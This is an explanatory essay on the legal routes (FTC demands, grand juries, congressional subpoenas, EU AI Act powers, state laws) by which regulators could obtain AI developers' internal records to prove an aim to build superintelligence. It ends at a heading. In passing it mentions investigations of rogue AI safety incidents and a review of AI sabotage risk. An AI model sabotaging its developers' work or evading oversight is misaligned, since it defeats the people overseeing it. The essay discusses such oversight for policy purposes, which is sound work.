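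CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to reporters and that the investigation had begun that summer. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson would not name them. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

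The FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers, and its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would compare what a company told its customers with what was true, and internal messages could show that staff knew the two differed. The marketing materials and incident records are therefore useful mainly when compared with each other. They may provide good evidence of what the companies knew about controlling their models, but probably much less about what they were trying to build. A roadmap towards superintelligence might still be relevant if, for example, a company had promised customers that people would check its models' work while planning to remove those people.

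An FTC commissioner must sign each demand under a resolution the commission has approved. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution for investigations of AI products and services. The demand must describe the suspected conduct and identify the law it may violate. The company's lawyers usually negotiate with FTC staff over whose files to search, and the company has up to 20 days to ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses, it faces no penalty until the FTC persuades a federal court to order compliance.

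A company that complies must also provide a sworn certificate that it has produced all the required documents in its possession, custody or control. In ordinary discovery, a lawyer's signature on the responses is usually enough. The FTC must keep the documents confidential, though it may share them with other law enforcers, give them to congressional committees or use them in court. The public may wait years to see them, and may never see them if the investigation ends without a lawsuit.

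Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It asked about the "strategic rationale" for each deal, among other things, and its staff published a report a year later. In a similar study, the FTC could ask every leading developer what capabilities it was aiming for, by what date and with how much computing power. It would need White House clearance to put identical questions to ten or more companies, but it could probably cover the leading American developers with fewer.

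Such a study is probably the closest the government can come under existing American law to asking AI companies directly about their aims. But lawyers would write the answers knowing that the FTC would read them, so the answers would resemble public statements more than entries in Brockman's journal. Investigators would therefore also need to request existing plans and budgets.

### Prosecutors, state attorneys general and Congress

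Federal prosecutors can obtain records through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. They do not need strong evidence of a crime first. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company objecting to a subpoena as irrelevant must show "no reasonable possibility" that the type of records requested will help the investigation, which very few companies can do.

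A grand jury cannot currently investigate an attempt to build superintelligence, because such an attempt is legal. It could still collect a developer's roadmaps while investigating securities fraud or computer crime. The Sanders–Casar bill would make the attempt a crime. But because of grand jury secrecy, civil officials ordinarily need a court order to see what a grand jury has collected, so prosecutors might hold a roadmap that the agency enforcing the ban could not read. An agency that expects to need such records should therefore demand them itself.

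State attorneys general investigate companies mainly under consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its October demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, Curi reports. Suing also gave them access to discovery. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have additional authority over OpenAI because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controls the company. Both examined its restructuring before allowing it in October 2025. An attorney general who suspected that a charity's directors had abandoned its mission could ask for the board papers without depending on a donor like Musk to sue in time.

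Congressional committees have the widest choice of subject, since they can investigate anything on which Congress could legislate. Superintelligence clearly qualifies, as several AI bills are pending. Committees are also the most likely to publish what they find. Zuckerberg's messages about buying Instagram first came out in July 2020, when a House antitrust subcommittee released them at a hearing, months before the FTC sued. But a committee chooses its documents for a political purpose, so readers should be at least as careful about selection as they are with trial exhibits.

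Committees have more trouble making people comply. The full House or Senate can vote to hold a witness in contempt, but it then depends on the Justice Department to prosecute, or has to bring a slow civil suit. The threat still works because few companies want the publicity. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that subpoenas for the board of the chip maker Nvidia looked likely in early December 2026, over allegations that a customer had diverted Nvidia chips to China. They expect many more once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

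### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Joe Biden came closest to collecting developers' plans routinely. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies for national defence, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training *or planning to train* with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it had performed in safety tests. Critics objected that he was stretching a law about military supply into a general power to regulate AI.

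Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power came from the Act, so a president could issue a similar order as long as Congress kept the relevant parts in force. Such reports would give a regulator the date and size of a planned training run, which it could check later, but not the reason for it. Investigators could best use them to decide when to request the internal papers justifying the run.

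### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission can already demand records from developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. The developers' duties under the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later under the Act's timetable. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

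Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The documentation must cover the developer's main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is "designed to optimise for". This is closer to a statement of purpose than anything American law routinely requires. But a developer could truthfully answer that it designed the model to predict text and then to earn high scores from a grading system, without mentioning what it hoped the model would lead to.

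If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, through the interface customers use or by examining source code. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations.

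Under Article 101, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for intentionally or negligently refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

These powers are much better suited to examining a model than a company's intentions. Neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices and search its email, as EU competition officials can. The Commission would also have to connect a request for board papers to one of the developer's duties under the Act, and developers have no duty to refrain from seeking superintelligence. The Act also largely excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, when a laboratory could do much of the work towards superintelligence. The laboratory would still have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model would pass 10^25 FLOP.

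### What California and New York require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for much of the rest. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (roughly, those of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion) and a report with each new frontier model.

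Some of what large developers must hand over is not made public. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they send California's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company pursuing superintelligence might never release its most capable system. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury.

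SB 53 lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. This is the law's one direct record-keeping duty, and it does not cover the emails, drafts and budget papers behind the documents. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general could have a reason to demand those records when investigating a suspected false statement.

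New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep a full copy of their safety plan for as long as they offered the model and for five years afterwards, and to show it to state officials on request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report incidents within 72 hours.

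State penalties for violations are capped at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A company spending billions on computing could treat that as a minor expense. A more basic limitation is that these laws require developers to explain how they manage danger, but not what they are trying to achieve, so a company could fully comply with its published framework while working towards superintelligence.

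### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would inspect the companies' internal operations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies most on private auditors. Under the version dated 22 July 2026, large developers would publish a risk framework and pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they were following it. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. Separate government-licensed organisations would assess the largest developers, including their governance policies and practices. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. Representative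 Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

An auditor under these rules might well read internal papers, such as the minutes of a decision to use a new model inside the company. But the auditor would be checking the developer against a framework the developer wrote. If that framework set no limits on superintelligence, a roadmap towards it would not be a violation, and the auditor would have little reason to mention the roadmap.

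Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had called in September for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). A company resisting an FTC demand for documents gains from delay, but a company waiting for approval to release a model loses money every week, so it has a reason to hand over what the regulator wants. That incentive would be much weaker for a project the company did not plan to release.

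The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access inside AI companies. Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December 2026, two weeks after an outline that promised incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would work within the companies and test models before both internal use and release. They would learn a good deal about what staff were working on. Reading the board's papers about a model's successor goes beyond testing, though, and a company would probably insist on a clear legal basis for it.

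The SAFE AI Act's provision on pacing may be its most useful part for finding evidence of developers' aims. It would let the government require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing their models. A company would have to write down how fast it meant to advance, and investigators could compare that official plan with its internal ones and with its use of chips. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

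The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has made a narrower proposal that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Such disclosures would help an enforcer worried about AI systems designing their successors, because investigators can measure this practice. A company would find it harder to disguise how much of its research AI was doing than to reword its goals.

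### Voluntary access and whistleblowers

Some developers let outsiders see internal records without a legal order. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic let METR read unpublished material.

The evidence METR reviewed is more recent and more technical than anything in the published court records, and METR was free to contradict the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the material could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and even a safety measure, yet the public still has to take METR's word for the conclusion. A regulator with compulsory powers could read the same evidence in full and keep it confidential, and the company could not end the arrangement if it disliked the result.

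A risk review may also reveal little about a company's aims. If reviewers found that AI was doing most of a company's research, that alone would not show whether the company was trying to reach superintelligence or only wanted cheaper research.

In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The White House has since partly met this request. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-chairs, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors' access will depend on their contracts unless the government sets minimum terms.

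Whistleblowers can tell investigators about records that nobody outside the company suspected existed. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

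California's special protection for employees with safety duties would not cover some of the people who know most about a company's aims, such as a planner who allocates chips or an assistant who prepares papers for the board. Older laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct, but working towards superintelligence is still legal. If it were banned, those laws would also protect a chip planner who reported it.

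A whistleblower usually has only some of the relevant records and may have chosen them out of anger or alarm. The tobacco papers that Merrell Williams stole gave researchers a narrow view of the industry until litigation produced millions more. Investigators would do best to use a leaked roadmap to decide which records to demand. If the company then produces the same document under oath, they no longer have to argue that it is genuine, and they can ask for earlier and later versions.

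### A demand for a regulator enforcing a ban

Suppose that a law forbids anyone to seek to develop superintelligence from 1 January 2028, and gives a regulator powers like the FTC's. In June 2028 a cloud company tells the regulator that an AI developer has moved a third of its training chips to a project called Larch, which has no obvious product. The regulator could send the developer the following demand:

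1. This investigation concerns whether you have sought to develop superintelligence since 1 January 2028. The term means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, whatever name you use for it.
2. Search the files of your chief executive, head of research, finance chief, board secretary, the leader of Larch and the person who allocates chips. Include chats, private notes about work and any personal phones they use for work.
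3. Cover the period from 1 January 2027 to the date of this demand.
4. Produce every roadmap for Larch and for your research as a whole, including drafts and rejected versions. State who wrote each one, who received it and what they decided.
5. Produce every request for more than 1 percent of your training chips, with the reasons given, the decision and logs showing what the chips then ran.
6. Produce all board papers, minutes and investor presentations that discuss abilities beyond the human level or AI systems that carry out AI research.
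7. Produce the goals and standing instructions that your staff gave to AI agents working on Larch.
8. Search the named people's messages for the terms on the attached list. State how many messages you searched, how many matched and who wrote them, and produce each match with the conversation around it.
9. Stop deleting these records today, including by automatic deletion, and keep them until we release you in writing.
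10. List everything you withhold and give the legal ground, such as privilege.
11. Within 45 days, have a senior officer swear that your production is complete. The officer must name the systems you searched, those you did not and any records you know to be missing.

The demand identifies six people and a period of about 18 months so that it can pass the *Morton Salt* test. A request for "all documents concerning AGI" would cover most of what an AI company writes. A judge might well find it too indefinite, and the regulator could not read all the results.

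The regulator can compare Larch with records from 2027. If Larch has the same staff, code and chip budget as a superintelligence programme that supposedly closed in December 2027, that is good evidence that the company kept the programme's aim after the ban. If the company really did abandon the programme, the records should show its staff and chips going elsewhere, so the company may benefit from producing them.

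Rejected drafts and recipients' names help to distinguish a pitch from an adopted plan. Chip requests matter even more, because anyone who wants thousands of chips has to justify the request to someone who can refuse it. Instructions to AI agents are a newer kind of evidence. An engineer may joke about superintelligence with a colleague, but has little reason to joke when giving an agent a goal to pursue for a month.

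The regulator needs each author's message count, as well as the matches, to judge how much weight to give a few damning lines from a large archive.

Sworn certification makes an incomplete response riskier for the officer who signs it, but that officer relies on what other employees report and could be wrong without knowing it. Investigators can look next at the systems that the developer lists as not searched. They can also check the response against records that the developer does not control. If the cloud company billed the developer for 40,000 chips in March 2028 and the approvals account for only 25,000, either some of the approvals are missing or somebody assigned 15,000 chips without writing down why.

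## Legal limits on demands for internal records

The developer behind Larch would probably have its lawyers look for grounds to refuse parts of the regulator's demand. Most of the grounds available in American law would still let the regulator obtain roadmaps and budgets, but some would protect the records that best explain why the developer carried on. The regulator might not be able to obtain any records from a developer or archive abroad.

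### Legal advice

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice and the advice itself. It exists because clients will not ask questions they expect an opponent to read, and a lawyer who doesn't know the facts cannot help them follow the law.

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended the privilege to companies' ordinary employees. The drug maker Upjohn had learned that a foreign subsidiary might have paid off government officials, so its top lawyer sent managers abroad a confidential questionnaire, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who would act on the lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior staff often know what the lawyer needs to find out. It added that the privilege covers communications but not the facts in them. An engineer could refuse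 to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about Larch, but she would still have to answer the regulator's questions about what Larch does.

Copying a lawyer on a business plan does not protect it from disclosure. If the head of research sends the chief executive a roadmap and copies the general counsel, nobody has asked for legal advice. Some messages mix business and legal questions, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether, to be protected, such a message must have legal advice as its main purpose or only as a significant one. A judge can order the company to black out the legal passages and produce the rest.

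OpenAI has fought over this line in its copyright litigation. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen, and OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI want to know why, because if it deleted them for fear of liability, it may have known that it was infringing copyright.

OpenAI claimed privilege over a Slack conversation among ten people about the deletion. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang, who later ordered the company to hand over parts of Brockman's journal, told it to produce the messages. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes her finding that most were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". A lawyer had only renamed the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and she ruled that the names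 were not privileged either. The disputed documents also included strategies for acquiring more books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025), and she rejected OpenAI's privilege claims for most of the documents.

The messages in which staff did consult lawyers about the deletion were harder to get. OpenAI's lawyers had told the authors in March 2024 that the company deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". They later withdrew that explanation and said all the reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost the privilege, partly because it kept changing its position. She also thought that OpenAI, by denying wilful infringement, was in effect claiming good faith. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she had read a sample of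 the messages and called them "likely probative of willfulness".

The district judge in charge of the case set her ruling aside in February 2026. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2026) reasoned that "non-use" revealed nothing a lawyer had advised, so OpenAI had not disclosed privileged material by mentioning it. He also held that a defendant who merely denies wilfulness is not relying on its lawyers' advice. OpenAI kept its lawyers' messages private by promising not to argue that it believed its conduct was lawful. If that argument had succeeded, it could have reduced damages to $200 per infringement, compared with up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but making it would have given the authors access to the messages.

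A developer accused under a ban could likewise deny that Larch was aimed at superintelligence and withhold its lawyers' messages, as long as it did not claim to have relied on their opinion that the project was legal. This could be a serious loss to the regulator, because any large developer would consult lawyers when a ban took effect, and the discussions in which it decided whether to close, rename or continue a project might be the best evidence of the project's aim.

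The main exception is for communications that further a crime or fraud. The party seeking a message must show probable cause to believe that it furthered the offence and that someone intended it to help commit or hide it. Stein agreed with Wang that the authors had not shown this. Wang had pointed out that any discussion of deleting the books must have come after the alleged piracy, and Stein noted that OpenAI eventually handed over copies of the datasets it had recovered, though the authors say these copies are incomplete.

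Timing would be less of an obstacle under a ban, because an attempt to build superintelligence would normally take months or years, and staff would be writing to lawyers throughout. A question to a lawyer about whether the ban covers Larch would still be privileged, but a request for help disguising Larch from inspectors probably would not be. The regulator would need some evidence of the disguise before it could see the request, but under *United States v. Zolin* (1989) a judge can read disputed messages privately on the basis of fairly modest evidence.

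### Conversations with chatbots

An executive may try out a plan on a chatbot before showing it to anyone else. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York issued the first federal ruling on whether such chats are privileged, in the case of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner knew he was the target of an investigation when he used Anthropic's Claude to outline possible defences, and he later shared the resulting documents with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of them when they searched his home.

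Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Attorney-client privilege did not protect them because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' chats to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, and Rakoff wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He also refused to apply the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because neither the lawyers nor anyone acting for them had prepared the documents.

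Other courts have applied work-product protection more broadly. Federal judges in Michigan and Colorado protected self-represented litigants' AI materials, reasoning that typing something into a chatbot does not disclose it to an adversary, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable*. Courts in Texas and New York have since ruled similarly, the law firm Jones Walker reports. In the New York case, the litigant compared using the chatbot to making notes on a legal pad, and the court agreed, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*. These rulings may conflict with *Heppner* less than they appear to, because someone without a lawyer has to work out his own legal strategy.

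None of this would help a research director who asks a chatbot to draft a roadmap towards superintelligence, because she is neither seeking legal advice nor preparing for a lawsuit. If she uses her employer's own model, the conversation could stay within the company, which would remove one of Rakoff's reasons, but the model still would not be a lawyer. The company would also hold the logs, so the regulator could demand them like any other internal record. The logs may be better evidence of aims than email, because people often tell a chatbot what they want and why.

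### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case, but companies have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president and sole shareholder of two small companies argued that handing over their records would incriminate him. The Supreme Court ruled that he had to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced them. This right would not protect Larch's roadmaps and chip requests, even if they incriminated its chief executive.

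In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Court held that the government does not compel testimony by demanding personal papers that someone wrote voluntarily. Handing them over can still be a kind of testimony, because the person is admitting that the papers exist, are in their possession and match the subpoena's description. If the government already knows all that, the admission adds little and the person must comply.

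Prosecutors subpoenaed eleven broad categories of documents from Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, and promised him immunity for the act of producing them. He produced 13,120 pages, and they used what they found to charge him with tax crimes. In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected this use of the documents because Hubbell had needed to search his own mind to identify and assemble them, and prosecutors had not shown that they already knew about the papers.

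Suppose a founder of the company behind Larch keeps a journal like Brockman's, and prosecutors suspect her of breaking the ban. If she keeps it in her work account and uses it to record meetings, a judge might treat it as a company record, in which case *Braswell* would apply. If it is personal and nobody else knows about it, complying with a subpoena for "all private notes about Larch" would require her to admit that such notes exist, and she could probably refuse. Her case would be much weaker if a colleague had already described the journal to investigators and told them where she kept it. The Supreme Court left open in *Fisher* whether a personal diary deserves special protection, and it has never settled the point.

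Prosecutors could avoid most of this by getting a search warrant. Agents who find a journal themselves do not need the founder to admit anything, and the government obtained Heppner's chats this way. A warrant requires probable cause that she has committed a crime and that the place to be searched contains evidence of it. If the journal is on an encrypted device, agents may also need her passcode, and state supreme courts disagree about whether she can refuse to reveal it.

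Brockman had to hand over his journal in civil discovery and answer questions about it. A witness in a civil case can invoke the Fifth Amendment if there is a real risk of prosecution, but the jury may then hold the silence against the witness, which a criminal jury may not do. A regulator seeking a fine, unlike a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence, could therefore ask a court to draw conclusions from a founder's refusal to answer. This gives lawmakers who want evidence of purpose some reason to include civil penalties in a ban as well as criminal ones.

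### Retaliation and the right to associate

Officials can use a demand for records to punish speech they dislike. On 16 November 2023 the watchdog group Media Matters reported that advertisements on Musk's platform X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. Four days later, X sued the group. The same day, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a fraud investigation into Media Matters. He then demanded records of its funding, reporting process and communications about Musk's purchase of X.

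In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (Edwards, 2025), a federal appeals court left in place a temporary block on Paxton's demand. Edwards explained that to win its retaliation claim, Media Matters had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that Paxton's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that he had acted because of the speech. Its editors had declined to publish some articles, and staff had become reluctant to discuss related topics even among themselves. The evidence of Paxton's motive came from his public statements, including a press release that called the group "radical", not from his office's files. Paxton never disputed that he was retaliating, so the case is a poor guide to disputes in which an official denies it.

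The FTC later sent the group its own demand, which covered the group's budgets and "all analyses or studies" it had made of social-media advertising (D.C. Circuit, 2025). A district judge blocked that demand too. The appeals court voted two to one to keep the block in place, citing "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports.

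These were exceptional cases. A company can normally object only once the agency asks a court to enforce its demand, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. The Supreme Court made earlier challenges easier for some organisations on 29 April 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had ordered a religious nonprofit to name all its donors except those who gave through one web page. The justices ruled unanimously that the nonprofit could sue in federal court at once, because such a demand discourages donors as soon as an official makes it. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) notes that a promise of confidentiality did not remove the harm, partly because information can leak from government files.

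The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* explains that the Court decided only that the nonprofit could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful. A commercial developer could not easily use the ruling to withhold a roadmap, because a roadmap does not identify anyone's donors or members. The ruling would matter more if a regulator asked a nonprofit laboratory who funded it, or an association of volunteer programmers for its membership list.

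A developer that had publicly attacked the ban might still accuse the regulator of retaliation. The regulator would have a stronger defense if it chose its targets by a rule published in advance, such as investigating every company that moves more than a certain number of chips to a project with no declared product. The developer would have a stronger claim if an official called its founders dangerous fanatics on television the day before sending the demand.

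### Relevance, burden and secrecy

Litigants can also object that a demand is irrelevant, too burdensome or a threat to their trade secrets. Musk's companies X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have tested all three objections in a suit against Apple and OpenAI. They claim that Apple and OpenAI shut out competitors by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone.

In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused in January to make OpenAI hand over its source code. Ray found that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if it had been relevant, Ray wrote, Musk's companies should first have tried to get what they needed from less sensitive material.

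Their lawyers also wanted the files of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence before he left in 2024. 9to5Mac reports that the court later refused to add a high-ranking former OpenAI researcher to the search. This was presumably Leike. His files would be among the most likely to show what OpenAI thought it was building, but the case was about competition on the iPhone.

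Executives' files are not automatically open to search either. In May, Ray told Apple to search the files of its software chief, Craig Federighi, who had probably made key decisions about the OpenAI deal. Ray did not require a search of chief executive Tim Cook's files, because Musk's lawyers had not shown that Cook had anything Federighi lacked. An investigator of Larch might likewise have to show that the chief executive's messages contain something other employees' files lack, which is another reason to begin with the people who allocate chips.

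Musk's companies lost a similar argument, that his Tesla and SpaceX email accounts were beyond their control. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled in May that an executive who uses other accounts for company business brings those accounts within the company's control. District Judge Mark Pittman upheld the decision in June, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. He wrote that it was enough that xAI's finance chief had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, even without other evidence. Mealey's *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025) reported that another judge had reached the same result in *Musk v. Altman* in July 2025.

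These rulings make it harder to hide a plan by discussing it from another company's account. Wang went further in the newspapers' copyright case. The SDNY Blog reports that she ordered the production of some direct messages that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had sent on X, although OpenAI argued that a California law barred it from asking employees for access to their social media.

Trade secrecy usually affects who may read a record rather than whether the company must produce it. If a court sealed a roadmap, a regulator would ordinarily still see the whole document, but the public would have to trust the regulator's description of the developer's aims.

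### Records held abroad

An American court can order a company under its authority to produce records the company controls in another country. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that litigants need not go through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's for evidence. A judge will weigh the foreign country's interests, especially if its law forbids the transfer, but an American developer could not avoid producing its roadmaps just by storing them in Dublin.

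A foreign company with no American presence is much harder to reach, and the Convention may be the only formal route. X and xAI used it to seek documents from Asian companies that run "super apps", which combine services such as messaging and payments. South Korea refused the request about the Kakao app as too broad. Singapore rejected four more requests, according to 9to5Mac's *Singapore court denies xAI's requests for documents*. Singaporean officials objected that competition claims fell outside the Convention, that some of the company names did not match the local business register, and that asking for whole categories of documents was a "fishing expedition".

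A regulator enforcing a ban could expect at least as much resistance. The Convention covers only civil and commercial matters, and countries disagree about whether that includes a regulator's case. Prosecutors can use separate treaties, but these often require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a country that allowed superintelligence research could refuse to help. China also bars organisations from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

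A foreign regulator's request for "all documents about advanced AI" would probably fail in Singapore, even if both countries had banned superintelligence. A request for the minutes of a named board meeting would have a better chance, but the regulator would have to know about the meeting, which is hard without someone inside the company or a cooperative government. An international ban would therefore need its own rules for obtaining records, and the governments that joined would have to agree in advance to enforce one another's demands.

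### How strong the limits should be

The best argument for strong limits is that a purpose-based ban would give officials an unusually good excuse to read people's private writing. Almost anything an AI researcher writes about the future could be relevant to whether she wants superintelligence, so a hostile administration could use the ban to search the files of a company it disliked. Collecting these records also creates a security risk that ordinary business investigations rarely raise, because a regulator holding detailed plans for building superintelligence would be an attractive target for thieves, including foreign governments.

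Legal advice also helps people comply with the law. A new ban would leave many cases uncertain, and an engineer who could not privately ask whether an experiment was legal might just run it. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) criticises Rakoff's ruling on similar grounds, as a threat to the legal help people can get from AI. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) says he was probably right about privilege.

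Supporters of narrower limits can reply that the developer holds nearly all the evidence of its purpose. Outsiders cannot observe a decision to continue a banned programme under a new name, and a mistake could matter far more than in a copyright case. Companies also claim privilege too broadly, as OpenAI did when it withheld a conversation in which its lawyer had only renamed the channel. If courts accepted such claims, a developer could keep records of its most ambitious project from disclosure by having a lawyer attend every meeting about it.

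A ban's drafters can deal with that without weakening the privilege itself. They could let a judge do what Wang did and quickly read a sample of the messages a developer withholds. They could also require a non-lawyer to record the business reasons for every large allocation of chips. A developer that then claimed all its reasons were legal advice would be admitting it had broken the record-keeping rule.

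For a developer in the regulator's own country, privilege would probably be the greatest obstacle to proving purpose. The right against self-incrimination would mostly protect individuals' private papers, and objections about relevance would carry much less weight once purpose was part of the offence. Despite privilege, the regulator could still obtain chip logs, budgets and whatever engineers told one another. For a developer in a country that has not joined the ban, the border would matter more than all the other limits combined, because the dispute might never reach a judge who could consider them.

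## Deleted messages and documents written with a court in mind

Privilege and foreign borders can keep existing records from a regulator, but people may also write differently, or stop writing, once they expect outsiders to read their words. OpenAI's founders seem to have given little thought to juries when they quarrelled by email in 2017. Managers at AI companies now know that Brockman had to read from his private journal in court, so they have a reason to be more careful.

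Thoughts that were never written down leave no gap for investigators to notice. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he would rather not discuss fundraising and hardware by email. If well-advised executives stop writing candidly but other employees don't, the candid remarks that survive will come mostly from people who know less about the company's plans. A search that finds nothing also becomes weaker evidence that a company isn't aiming for superintelligence. In the invented example of 1,000 AI companies, a thorough search that found no funded roadmap lowered the chance that a company had this aim from 30 percent to about 15 percent. If half the companies with such a roadmap kept it out of their files, the same search would lower the chance only to about 24 percent.

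Deletion is easier to notice than writing with a court in mind, because recipients may keep copies and server logs may show that a message once existed. If a company deletes every chat after a day but its staff discuss all subjects in both chat and email, the surviving records are fewer but still fairly representative. If staff move sensitive subjects to the disappearing chats, the surviving emails will make the company look more cautious than it was.

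People can also write documents for outsiders to find. Suppose the head of research at the company behind Larch writes in a memo, "To be clear, Larch is a coding product and we have no interest in superintelligence." This could be true, but a company hiding the aim would be at least as likely to write it, so the memo alone is almost no evidence. It would be stronger evidence if it also told engineers to cancel a self-improvement experiment and they did. An investigator should also ask whether the recipients needed the information, since engineers working on a coding product seldom need a statement about superintelligence.

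### Google's disappearing chats

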